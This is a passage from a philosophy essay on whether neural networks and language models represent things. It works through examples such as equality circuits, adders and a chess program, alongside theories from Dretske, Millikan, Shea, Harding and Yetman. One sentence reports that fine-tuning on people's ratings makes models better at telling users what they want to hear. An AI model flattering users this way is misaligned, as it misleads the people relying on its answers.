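How an output is used can also show how to group activations, which vary continuously. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from Shagrir in which a device's output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and intermediate if one is low and the other high. The device computes OR if we group intermediate voltages with high ones, and AND if we group them with low ones. Similarly, the alarm component from earlier acts as an OR gate, but it would act as an AND gate if the alarm sounded only at a total of 2.

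This affects Egan's claim that vehicles are real independently of their content, since a vehicle is a group of physical states. Mace and Roskies object in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists identify vehicles by first assuming what the vehicles represent and then looking for signals that correlate with it. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists have to look for a variable such as a feature of the stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. The alarm example suggests that use can sometimes justify a grouping without any assumption about content, because whether a total of 1 sets off the alarm makes a physical difference.

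The training task gives us a reason to read a network's final output in a particular way. If a network was rewarded for saying whether two pairs were alike, it makes sense to treat its output as an answer to that question. But we can't use the training task to choose between two interpretations of the same inner workings, because training depends only on errors in the output. Cummins makes a similar point about evolution, which depends on an animal's physical structure but not on which of two equally good interpretations we give that structure. The training task is even less informative about arithmetic in a language model, since the model mostly learned to predict text of all kinds.

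### Relative to a reading of the whole

The ambiguity can extend to an entire device. The multiplier described earlier found 3 × 4 by adding 3 to a running total four times. Suppose we still read its counter as 4, but read the running total and the number it adds as powers of two, so that n stands for 2ⁿ and 3 stands for 8. The total now goes from 1 to 8, 64, 512 and 4,096, so the device has raised 8 to the fourth power. Every step is correct on this reading too, and nothing inside the device rules it out.

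Ramsey's assumption that the outer inputs and output stand for 3, 4 and 12 rules out the alternative reading. The running total eventually becomes the output, so if each pattern stands for the same number throughout the device, the total before the last round must stand for 9 and not 512. Curtis-Trudel defends a general version of this idea, that a physical system has only one computational identity once the scheme for labelling its states is fixed.

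Fixing the meaning of a system's inputs and outputs still leaves some freedom in how we interpret its internal parts, but that freedom may not matter. In the equality circuit, we can swap 0 and 1 in the outputs of both B1 and B2 and say that these gates check for difference. Gate C still gives the right answer, because swapping both of its inputs does not change whether they are equal. B2's output also still tells us whether the faces match, since they match exactly when they do not differ. Similarly, position 2 in the network above might stand for the number 4 or for its base-2 logarithm, 2. A number is 4 exactly when its base-2 logarithm is 2, so both readings connect the state to the same fact about the input.

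Other cases allow many more readings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers studied a small network that had learned to compute XOR, which gives 1 if two inputs differ. They ran every possible circuit within the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had 535.8 consistent readings of its components as logic gates. This is an undercount, because the method did not consider gates made up of several neurons.

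The network's inputs and output had fixed meanings throughout, so fixing those meanings is not enough to determine how a network divides its task. Researchers also need evidence about which division is correct and limits on how they match a network's states to an algorithm's steps, because without any limits every network provably implements every algorithm.

The argument from task decomposition therefore supports only a conditional answer. If we have fixed what a network's inputs and outputs stand for, and have good evidence that one of its parts adds as a step in the network's task, we can say that the states feeding that part represent the numbers it adds. This still allows equivalent descriptions, such as a number and its logarithm. If we know only that an isolated component takes states 2 and 3 to state 5, we cannot use the argument to determine whether the component adds 2 and 3 or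 multiplies 4 and 8, or whether its input states stand for anything.

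## What do theories based on information and use require?

The argument from task decomposition does not specify what relation between a state and a feature makes the state represent the feature. Several philosophers have tried to describe that relation without relying on anyone's interpretation of the state. They usually begin with the information a state carries about the world and add a requirement about how the system uses that information or came to use it.

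### How much information a state carries

In this debate, a state carries information about a feature if the two correlate. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of smoke coming from the windows of a house, which raises the probability of a fire inside. The standard measure of such correlations is *mutual information*. For a state R and a feature Z, it is

I(R;Z) = H(R) − H(R|Z).

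H(R) is the *entropy* of the state, which measures how uncertain we are about its value. If R takes each value r with probability p(r), then H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r), measured in bits. A state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit, and a state that never changes has an entropy of zero. H(R|Z) is the average uncertainty about R that remains once we know Z.

For example, gate B2 in the equality circuit receives the states A3 and A4, one for each face, and outputs 1 if the faces have the same expression. The table gives the results for this gate and for the alarm component that adds the outputs of two movement sensors. In these calculations, each face is equally likely to smile or frown, whatever the other does, and each sensor independently outputs 1 half the time.

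| State | Feature | Entropy of the state | Entropy once we know the feature | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Second face's expression | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A4, if it is wrong a quarter of the time | Second face's expression | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B2's output | Second face's expression | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2's output | Whether the faces match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm component's total | Whether the first sensor detects movement | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

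How much a result reveals about the operands depends on the operation. The gate B2 compares the expressions of two faces, but its output carries no information about either one, because the faces match half the time whether a given face smiles or frowns. The alarm component's total does carry information about each sensor, since a total of 2 means that both sensors detected movement and a total of 0 means that neither did.

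Carrying information is not enough for representation. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. A state also carries information about many features at once. We can't just choose the feature it correlates with most strongly, because, according to Shea, a neural state usually correlates best with the neural states that cause it or result from it. This problem is worse in large networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and the properties researchers look for grows with the size of the model.

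### Dretske and the firing pin

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents a feature if it depends on the feature in a lawlike way, and if the system came to use the state *because* of that dependence. Suppose an animal has an internal state that takes one value when a peanut is on its left and another when it is on its right. At first, this state has no influence on where the animal reaches. When the animal happens to reach to the correct side, it gets the peanut, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and that movement. The state eventually comes to control the reach because it indicates where the peanut is, so on Dretske's account it represents the peanut's location.

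On this view, the correlation explains why the animal is wired as it is, while the state triggers each reach. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the relevant information for Dretske is what the state carries at the end of the learning period. The state can therefore keep its content later when there is no peanut.

Ramsey objects that the firing pin of a gun meets Dretske's conditions. The pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunmakers include it for that reason, but it doesn't represent the pulling of the trigger. A spark plug provides a similar link between a car's accelerator and its drive shaft. In both cases, we can fully explain what the part does by saying that one event reliably causes another. Ramsey thinks the same is true of neurons that respond to edges in the visual field, and concludes that neuroscientists have no good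 reason to call them representations.

Sprevak agrees that the firing pin meets Dretske's conditions without representing anything, but rejects Ramsey's conclusion about neurons. An animal can use the activity of its edge-detecting neurons as a substitute for edges when it reasons about its surroundings. We explain why that reasoning succeeds by treating the activity as standing for edges. Dretske's conditions are not enough to make a state a representation, but if the state has this wider role, they might still determine *what* it represents.

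Sprevak's reply makes it important to specify this wider role. It must involve more than having further effects, since the firing pin has those too.

### Millikan and Neander

Ruth Millikan's account starts with the *consumer*, the component that takes a state as input and acts on it. The state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's resulting behaviour to succeed. Millikan understands success in evolutionary terms, so the relevant condition is the one that explains how such behaviour helped the consumer's ancestors survive and reproduce.

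The standard example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. This response survived natural selection because there tended to be nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in that direction. Its meaning includes the location because a different dance would have sent the bees elsewhere. Even a dance at an angle that no bee has ever used would have a meaning, since bees evolved to respond to angles according to a general rule. If the same reasoning applied to a network trained to add, its input states could stand for numbers that it had never received during training.

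Other theorists, such as Karen Neander, emphasise the system that produces the state (Harding, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*). On Neander's view, a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to.

The two approaches differ on what a frog's visual state represents when the frog strikes at a fly. Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things. Millikan thinks it represents food, because striking helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious. Unlike Egan, both think that some fact about the frog determines what the state represents.

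### Shea's account of success

A trained network has no evolutionary ancestors in the ordinary sense. Millikan allows for functions that come from learning, but Shea doubts that a general-purpose learning mechanism gives each state it produces a sufficiently specific function. Shea also doubts that we can always identify a consumer. Brain areas interact through feedback and through connections that bypass stages of processing, so there may be no single component whose behaviour fixes the content of a state.

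Shea therefore starts with what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping to keep the system in existence. An internal state represents a feature if its correlation with that feature directly helps explain how the system performs its task functions. This could exclude the firing pin, since a gun fires in response to one kind of input and doesn't adjust to different circumstances.

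One of Shea's own examples contains a comparing component. A device moves along a line until it reaches a power source. State *r* correlates with the device's position, and state *t* with the position of the source. A component subtracts one from the other to produce

δ = t − r,

and δ determines a fourth state, *a*, which sets the device's velocity. If the device is at position 2 and the source is at position 7, then δ is 5 and the device moves forward. When r reaches 7, δ is 0 and it stops. Shea counts all four states as representations, because together these correlations explain how the device reaches the source from different starting points.

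This also helps choose between possible contents of r. Suppose a lamp sits at one end of the line, so the light fades steadily along it. Then r correlates with brightness as well as position. But the correlation with brightness explains the device's success less directly, because we have to add that brightness varies with position. Shea suggests a practical test that usually gives the same answer, which is to compare how much strengthening each correlation would improve the device's success. Here, making r a more reliable guide to position would help the device reach the source more than making it a more reliable guide to brightness would.

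State t could still stand for the position of a power source or of a place worth reaching, and Shea accepts that nothing in such a simple device determines which.

Shea applies the account to how people and some other animals compare numbers. They can judge whether they have heard more tones than they have seen objects, and they find it easier to compare 5 with 10 than 5 with 6. There is evidence that one region of the brain registers the numbers in a common form, whichever sense they come from. Shea thinks this region's activity represents simply a number each time, rather than a number of tones on one occasion and a number of objects on another, because this better explains how the brain can compare them. So how a system uses a state can affect which content we should assign to it.

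### When a relation between states matters

A system can also rely on relations between its states. Each of a rat's *place cells* is active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another. In several models of how rats plan routes, activity spreads through these cells before the rat moves, and the rat takes the route that this activity covers fastest. This works because the tendency of cells to activate one another matches the nearness of their locations.

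More precisely, there is a *structural correspondence* between a relation V on internal states and a relation H on things in the world if some function f assigns a thing to each state so that, for every pair of states,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

Such correspondences are very common. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could rank the calls by how high above the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't compare one call with another, so the ranking represents nothing. Shea therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to V and that H matter for the system's task functions.

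Williams (2025) applies these requirements to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Researchers have found that the models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams warns that this doesn't show that the models represent colours. A model may instead rely on a match between its activations and the way people use colour words, and that usage may itself match the colours.

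There is better evidence that models are sensitive to some relations between their states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model named the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries often moved the model towards the right capital, for example from China to Beijing, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

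A component that compares numbers is sensitive to a relation between states. Suppose it receives two activations and outputs 1 if the first is higher. If larger numbers produce higher activations, then the relation it responds to, "is higher than", corresponds to "is larger than" between the numbers. The network must also succeed at its task partly because of this correspondence.

Some comparisons can be explained without structural correspondence. Shea analyses the device on the line using correlations alone. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea distinguishes structural representation from *organisation*, in which similar states have similar contents. Organisation makes states easier to compute with, but it doesn't imply that a relation between them represents anything.

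### Criteria for neural networks

Harding turns ideas from these theories into criteria that researchers can test on language models. For a network doing some task, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

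Harding doesn't offer these criteria as a complete theory, and expects supporters of different theories to fill them in differently. Harding uses "pattern" to mean the whole range of activations that a part of the network has across the task's inputs. A single activation considered alone carries no mutual information, just as a state that never changes carries none. The network uses the information if reducing it, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, would make the network's output worse.

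Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

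Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but that information has nothing to do with how its owner navigates, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Yetman does not claim that the conditions are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

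Both versions require more than a causal effect. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes activity that merely varies with something of interest from a state that has a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. In another 2022 work, which Yetman quotes, Cao adds that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content of the representation". For example, changing an adder's state for 3 into its state for 4 should increase the result by one. If the network produced gibberish instead, we would know only that it needed the state for something.

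Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation condition, but Yetman and Harding disagree more significantly about whether representation is relative to a task. Harding holds that a pattern represents a property relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, just as having a map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other.

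Suppose a network uses the total from the alarm component both to sound an alarm and to send one guard for each sensor that has detected movement. By Harding's criteria, the total represents the number of active sensors relative to sending guards, but relative to sounding the alarm it only has to represent whether any sensors are active. Yetman would attribute a single content to the total if it enabled robust behaviour related to the number of active sensors. Yetman's claim is stronger because it gives us a reason to expect the same state to matter in new tasks involving that number. A researcher who has studied a network on only one task may have enough evidence for Harding's claim but not for Yetman's.

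It can also be unclear which task a network is performing. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. To identify the task, Williams looks at how the model was trained. The first stage rewards accurate prediction of the next piece of text, while later stages can reward answers that people prefer.

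In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against assuming that a model originally trained to predict text can do nothing else. Arithmetic is an easier case in one respect, because "12" is both the right answer to 3 × 4 and the answer people are most likely to write. Predicting text and answering correctly would require different answers to a problem that most people get wrong.

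### Where the vehicle is

Gate B2 compares the states A3 and A4, each of which carries one bit of information about a face. The circuit relies on these states to give correct answers. They can meet the theories' information and use conditions *because* B2 is their consumer. If a theory also requires a history, the circuit must have acquired this arrangement through a suitable process, such as training.

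B2's output carries one bit of information about whether the faces match, and gate C uses it to compare the two pairs. If we disconnected B2 from C, B2's output would carry the same information, but nothing would use it. The result of a comparison therefore meets the conditions only if some later part of the system uses it.

Disconnecting B2 would also affect whether its inputs count as representations. The circuit's answer would no longer depend on the faces, so A3 and A4 would no longer help it succeed. Having a consumer isn't enough if the consumer's output makes no difference. On a theory that bases a state's function on its history, such as Dretske's or Millikan's, the states might keep a function they had acquired before we broke the connection, but they would never have acquired that function if B2 had never been connected to anything.

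The gate is not a vehicle for the expressions. Its wiring stays the same whichever faces appear, so the wiring carries no information about them, and the gate's output carries no information about either face alone. Saying that B2 "represents what it acts on" can mean at most that the states it *receives* represent the expressions. This also fits Harding's method, which divides a network into an upstream and a downstream part and treats the activations that pass between them as the vehicle. The gate belongs to the downstream part if we divide the circuit just before B2, and to the upstream part if we divide it just after.

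A gate made of neurons has internal states, which complicates this slightly. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons implement B1. When the shapes differ, which neuron is active depends on which shape is the diamond, so together the neurons carry half a bit of information about each shape, assuming the shapes vary independently and each is a diamond half the time. But the network gives the same answer whichever shape is the diamond, so it doesn't use this information. The pair of neurons can therefore represent whether the shapes match without representing what each shape is.

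Addition is harder, because a later component may rely on a total that still carries information about the operands. Suppose a network sends one guard for each active sensor. Shea's requirement of a direct explanation gives a better answer here than a crude test of use. The right number of guards arrives because the total correlates with the *number* of active sensors, regardless of which ones they are. A crude test might instead suggest that the total represents the state of the first sensor, because removing the information about that sensor would also make the total less accurate.

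Researchers can choose where a component begins and ends. If they define the comparing component as the gate plus A3 and A4, it contains vehicles for the two expressions, but if they define it as the gate alone, those vehicles are outside it. The gate operates the same way under either definition.

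## When a circuit gives a wrong answer, has it misrepresented something?

Harding requires that a representation be able, at least in principle, to be wrong, and Yetman does not. Many other theorists agree with Harding, because a state that could never be wrong is hard to distinguish from a mere effect of its cause.

### The frog and the bee

Millière and Buckner explain the problem with a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies-or-bees, so it is correct even when the frog strikes at a bee. We could explain away any other apparent mistake the same way, by adding its cause to what the state represents. Having a cause also isn't enough to make something correct or incorrect, since a knee jerk has causes and nobody thinks of it as either.

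Measuring information doesn't help us decide whether a circuit has misrepresented something. In the earlier table, a state that was wrong about a face's expression a quarter of the time carried 0.19 bits about it. A state that was wrong three-quarters of the time would carry the same amount, because mutual information depends on how well we can predict the expression from the state, not on which value of the state counts as "smile".

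Most theorists therefore appeal to function, meaning what a state is *supposed* to respond to or be used for. According to Millière and Buckner, errors can then arise in two ways. Something other than the proper cause may produce the state, or the system may use the state in a way that doesn't suit its content.

Theorists who assign different functions to a representation also disagree about which cases are errors. On Neander's account, a frog that strikes at a bee has represented it correctly, because the bee is small, dark and moving. On Millikan's account, the frog has misrepresented the bee if bees are not good to eat.

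### Adding with mistakes, or computing something else

Suppose a component receives states for two digits and outputs the right sum for 99 of the 100 possible pairs, but outputs 14 when it receives 7 and then 8. We can say that it adds and makes one mistake, or that it perfectly computes a different function, which matches addition except that 7 and then 8 give 14. Taken literally, Cummins's condition for instantiating addition favours the second description, because the condition has to hold for every input.

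Here each state stands for the same thing under both descriptions, so we can't choose between them by fixing what the inputs and outputs stand for. The AND/OR gate was different because its two readings assigned different values to the same voltages.

Saul Kripke made a similar problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added smaller numbers has given answers that fit both addition and quus. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus all along, and should answer 125 rather than 5 to 68 + 57. The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle this, because people are also disposed to get some sums wrong, so the function that fits all of someone's dispositions isn't addition. Likewise, when a researcher runs the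 component on all 100 pairs, its outputs fit the deviant function exactly and fit addition with one exception.

Geiger and colleagues raise the problem for a network that nearly implements the equality circuit. When given a certain pair of different items, the network enters the state it normally enters for matching items, and then gives the wrong answer. The natural description is that the network has misrepresented the items as being the same. We could also describe the network using an altered circuit, with the exception built into its gate. Strictly speaking, the network implements this altered circuit, and on that description it has made no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent only if we have some reason to prefer the less accurate description.

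### Is the simpler description the right one?

One possible reason is that researchers who attribute simpler algorithms may generally make better predictions, as Geiger and colleagues suggest. This seems plausible for the component that adds digits, since "it adds" is simpler than "it adds, except that 7 and 8 give 14".

The equality circuit is a less clear case. Suppose the altered gate outputs 1 for a smile followed by a frown, as well as for two matching faces. It then outputs 0 only when the first face frowns and the second smiles, so it correctly determines whether the first face is at least as happy as the second. That property is about as simple as whether the faces match. The whole circuit still gives the wrong answer to the original task for 4 of its 16 possible inputs.

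The simplest description of a network may also be one on which it never makes a mistake, even if its answers are often wrong. For example, a network might add two-digit numbers but drop every carry, so that it gives 32 for 27 + 15. "It adds each column separately and keeps the last digit" is a simple rule that predicts every answer, but a user who wanted sums would say that the network adds badly.

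A related way to avoid attributing an error to a circuit is to attribute a narrower content to it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces and then tries it with arrows pointing up or down. If the child failed with the arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the relevant state represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. Failure on one pair of faces among many successes looks like an error, while failure on a whole new kind of item suggests that the content was narrower than we thought, but there is no obvious boundary between the two cases.

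Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity altogether. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means, but can't supply the fact that makes one of them true. A researcher who only wants good predictions may not mind, but whether a network has misrepresented something would then depend on which description is most useful. This is close to Egan's view of cognitive content.

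### Correction by a larger system

Geiger and colleagues also consider a standard that comes from the system around the component. If the larger system treats some responses as errors and tends to correct them, the intended algorithm is the ideal towards which those corrections push the component. Cameron Buckner has developed this idea into a "forward-looking" theory, which Millière and Buckner summarise as the view that a state represents whatever the agent's own error-correction mechanisms tend to make it indicate better. For example, if bad experiences with bees would make the frog's state less responsive to them, it is an error when a bee triggers that state now.

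This is harder to apply to a network whose weights no longer change. A language model might check its sum and replace 14 with 15, but that would correct the answer without changing the component. The training procedure does adjust the component in response to errors, but whether that procedure is part of the system is debatable.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, uses a stricter notion, on which a failure counts as misrepresentation only if the system's own organisation registers it. By this standard, a component whose mistakes only a researcher can detect would not be misrepresenting numbers. Wu does not claim that weaker notions of representation are illegitimate.

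### What the designers and users intend

Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, since even a broken machine's behavior exactly matches some mathematical function. This works for an ordinary calculator, whose engineers planned its parts, but is harder to apply to a trained network. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those components do.

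In reply, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that a system has the *deployment function* of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, whether or not anyone knows about it. Roman concrete, for instance, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming them.

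Similarly, if people use a chatbot for arithmetic, and one of its components helps by producing sums, that component malfunctions when it produces 14 from 7 and 8. Its output has the function of carrying information about the sum, so an output of 14 misrepresents the sum. An advantage of this view is that it fits the usual aim of interpretability researchers, which is to explain how well a model does the job people currently use it for.

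The disadvantage is that errors can appear and disappear without any change in the network. A teacher might use the same chatbot to write plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, and for that purpose 14 is a good output. The view also raises the same worry as Ramsey's argument, that a network's inner states get their content only from the people who use it.

### Can training on text give states functions that concern the world?

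The other main source of functions is training. A state that helped a network reduce its errors tends to survive further training, much as natural selection preserves useful traits. If training rewarded the answer 15 for 7 + 8, an output of 14 is a failure. But if a misprint in the training data gave the answer as 14 every time, a network that outputs 14 would be producing what training selected, even though its designers wanted 15.

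Language models present a more general version of this difficulty. In Williams's example, a model still names Warsaw as Poland's capital after the capital has moved to Kraków. If the only function of the model's states is to track what people write, those states may be correct. They misrepresent Poland only if they have a function that concerns Poland itself.

Millière and Buckner think that training on prediction puts strong pressure on a model's states to track grammar, but that this is a function within language. They cite Patrick Butlin's view that such training doesn't seem suited to giving states functions that concern the world. Supporters of this view can say that models answer many factual questions correctly because true sentences are often also common ones.

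Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models still have such functions. Texts carry information about the world because people who live in it wrote them, and a model can pick up this information indirectly, as we learn about quarks from books. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. If this rewards factual accuracy, training preserves some states because the information they carry about the world makes answers more accurate. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training on prediction alone may be enough to produce such functions in a restricted setting such as a board game, where tracking the position on the board helps a model predict the next move.

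Even without fine-tuning, a model trained to predict text may also track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Humans are partly the product of a process that favours reproduction, yet we track the truth in some areas. Similarly, the frog's state can have a function that concerns flies even though natural selection preserved it only for its effects on survival and reproduction. So it is partly an empirical question whether tracking the world helped the model predict text or whether tracking the text was enough.

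The appeal to fine-tuning also has a weakness. Herrmann and Levinstein say that fine-tuning on people's ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the raters haven't heard about Poland's new capital either, they will reward the answer "Warsaw", and the states that survive fine-tuning may track the raters' opinions.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, turns this into a general challenge for anyone who applies theories of animal representation to networks. It considers three options:

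- **Apply the theories unchanged.** This is unlikely to work, because most current AI systems have no direct causal contact with the world and have not undergone natural selection. It is also unclear whether their training counts as the right kind of learning.
- **Adjust the theories.** Indirect contact through human texts and pictures would have to be enough, and training would have to select states for information about the world itself, as opposed to human representations of it.
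- **Develop a different theory for networks.** If this also relied on information and selection, it might turn out to be the second option again. If it didn't, there would be less reason to use the methods of cognitive science on networks at all.

The abstract favours trying the third option but does not propose a theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that networks may need a substantially different theory, but they think any good theory must explain how error is possible.

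Simple arithmetic is again the easier case, because a state that leads the model to answer "14" when asked for 7 + 8 has failed whether its function concerns numbers or only numerals.

### Tracing a wrong verb to a wrong state

Even with a standard for the final answer, we can't tell from a wrong answer alone which state was wrong. If a network answers 14 to 7 + 8, the state for the first operand may have stood for 6, in which case the adding component added correctly. The operands may instead have been right and the result wrong, or a later layer may have processed a correct result incorrectly. Errors can also cancel out, as they do in the equality circuit if gates B1 and B2 are both wrong.

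Millière and Buckner propose a way to trace such errors, using verbs that must agree with their subjects. Suppose a language model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is". Researchers have already trained a probe, a separate model that predicts from the network's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. They have also found that removing this information makes the network choose wrong verbs. The test for misrepresentation then has two steps:

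1. Apply the probe to the activations that preceded the error, and check whether it reads "plural".
2. If it does, shift the activations towards values that the probe reads as "singular", leaving other information intact as far as possible, and check whether the model now chooses a singular verb.

If both checks succeed, they are evidence that the model chose the wrong verb because an internal state misrepresented the subject as plural. If the probe reads "singular" from the start, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in a later component that failed to use the information. If the probe reads "plural" but the shift doesn't change the verb, we have no good reason to blame that state. Researchers could apply the same method to the sum by checking whether a probe reads the first operand as 6, and whether changing the state so that the probe reads 7 makes the model answer 15.

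However, the test assumes that the state is *supposed* to carry information about the subject's number. Someone could propose that it represents the number of the nearest noun instead. The nearest noun is "cabinets", so the state would be correct, and the network's mistake would be relying on it to choose a verb. Both steps of the test would give the same results under either proposal. Trying more sentences would help, because a state that usually matches the subject when the two nouns differ in number is a poor guide to the nearest noun. But a critic could still propose a content that matches the subject's number in most sentences and the nearest noun's in the exceptions, which is the same move as redefining the sum of 7 and 8.

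Millière and Buckner accept that the test cannot show on its own that the state can be wrong. They hold that a theory of content must first provide the standard of correctness, and that the test can then support an explanation in terms of misrepresentation.

### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman argues that misrepresentation should not be among the criteria for representation. On Yetman's reading, Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But suppose someone uses an accurate map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way, and makes only half the turns the map indicates. They will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't have a map, or that the map is wrong.

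Inaccurate representations can also lead to success. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map that shows only Toronto's highways correctly is as good as a perfect one. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, because the outcome depends on how the system uses the state. Yetman adds that requiring representations to be capable of error would seem to exclude knowledge, which is a representational state, because nobody can *know* something false.

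Harding's defenders have answers to all three examples. The criterion requires only that a state could misrepresent, and both maps meet it. The highway map is wrong about the side streets, as the driver would discover after leaving the highway. To explain why the first traveller gets lost, we have to say that the map is right and the traveller is misusing it. Someone who correctly followed an inaccurate map might end up in the same place, and we can distinguish the two cases only if maps can be right or wrong. A defender can also say that the internal state we call knowledge could have occurred if the facts had been different, and that we would then have called it a false belief. Philosophers who think that knowledge is not a kind of belief would reject this last reply.

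Yetman may still be right that misrepresentation doesn't belong on a list of tests for individual states. Millière and Buckner cite a similar remark by David Chalmers, who regards the possibility of misrepresentation more as a condition that any adequate theory of content must meet than as something that determines a state's content.

Yetman's own four conditions seem not to meet this requirement. The frog's state carries information about flies and also about flies-or-bees. The frog can use both, and its strikes are robustly related to both, so the conditions seem to allow either content. If the content is flies-or-bees, a strike at a bee involves no error. Likewise, the output of the component that adds digits carries information about both the sum and the value of the deviant function, which are the same for 99 pairs out of 100. To say that the output for 7 and 8 misrepresents the sum,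 Yetman would have to add a standard of correctness, such as a function that the component acquired in training.

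## Can a circuit respond to a feature without any state that stands for it?

A wrong state can explain a wrong answer only if the system has a state that stands for the feature. But some systems follow a rule or respond to a feature even though none of their states seems to stand for it.

### The queen that came out early

Daniel Dennett described a chess program of this kind in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a rival program complained that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many other things, but Dennett pointed out that nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

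Suppose a chess program always chooses the move that leaves its pieces with the most squares to go to. A queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so early queen moves tend to score well. The program has states that stand for the positions of the pieces and the score of each move, but no state stands for its tendency to move the queen early, which results from how it scores moves.

Philosophers call this *tacit representation*. A system tacitly represents a rule or a piece of knowledge if the way it works embodies that rule or knowledge, but no separate state stands for it.

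Ramsey argues that this is only a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, and not a representation. Grush explains that the argument resembles Ramsey's case against treating every detector as a representation. People are inclined to treat a detector as a representation because certain things reliably cause it, and to treat tacit knowledge as one because it reliably causes certain things. Ramsey thinks a causal description is enough in both cases, so we lose no explanation by talking about dispositions instead. Dispositions are also everywhere. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't tacitly represent its own solubility.

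The best case for keeping the notion comes from a regress that Dennett discussed in "Styles of Mental Representation". Suppose a chess program stores the rule for moving knights as a sentence. Some part of the program has to look up the sentence and apply it. If that part needed a stored rule for applying rules, another part would have to apply that rule, and so on. The regress ends only if some part can apply a rule without a stored rule for doing so. Stored knowledge therefore depends on know-how that the system doesn't store, and it can seem arbitrary to call only the stored part knowledge.

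Ramsey can accept all of this and still call the know-how a disposition, even if a defender adds that know-how can be mistaken, whereas salt can't dissolve incorrectly. A program that moves its knights in straight lines breaks the rules of chess, but those rules apply to its moves whether or not anything inside the program represents them.

Saying that a model "represents" a preference may lead a researcher to look for a state to monitor or suppress. The chess program has no such state, so a programmer who wanted to remove its habit would have to change how it scores moves.

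### An equality circuit with a missing state

The chess program is too complicated for us to check every state, but Geiger and colleagues describe a variant of the equality circuit that we can check completely. The original circuit has one gate that compares the two shapes, another that compares the two faces, and a third that compares their results. The variant has the same four inputs and always gives the same answer, but its intermediate states are different:

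- D1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ.
- D2 is the final answer, which a single gate computes directly from all four inputs.
- C copies D2.

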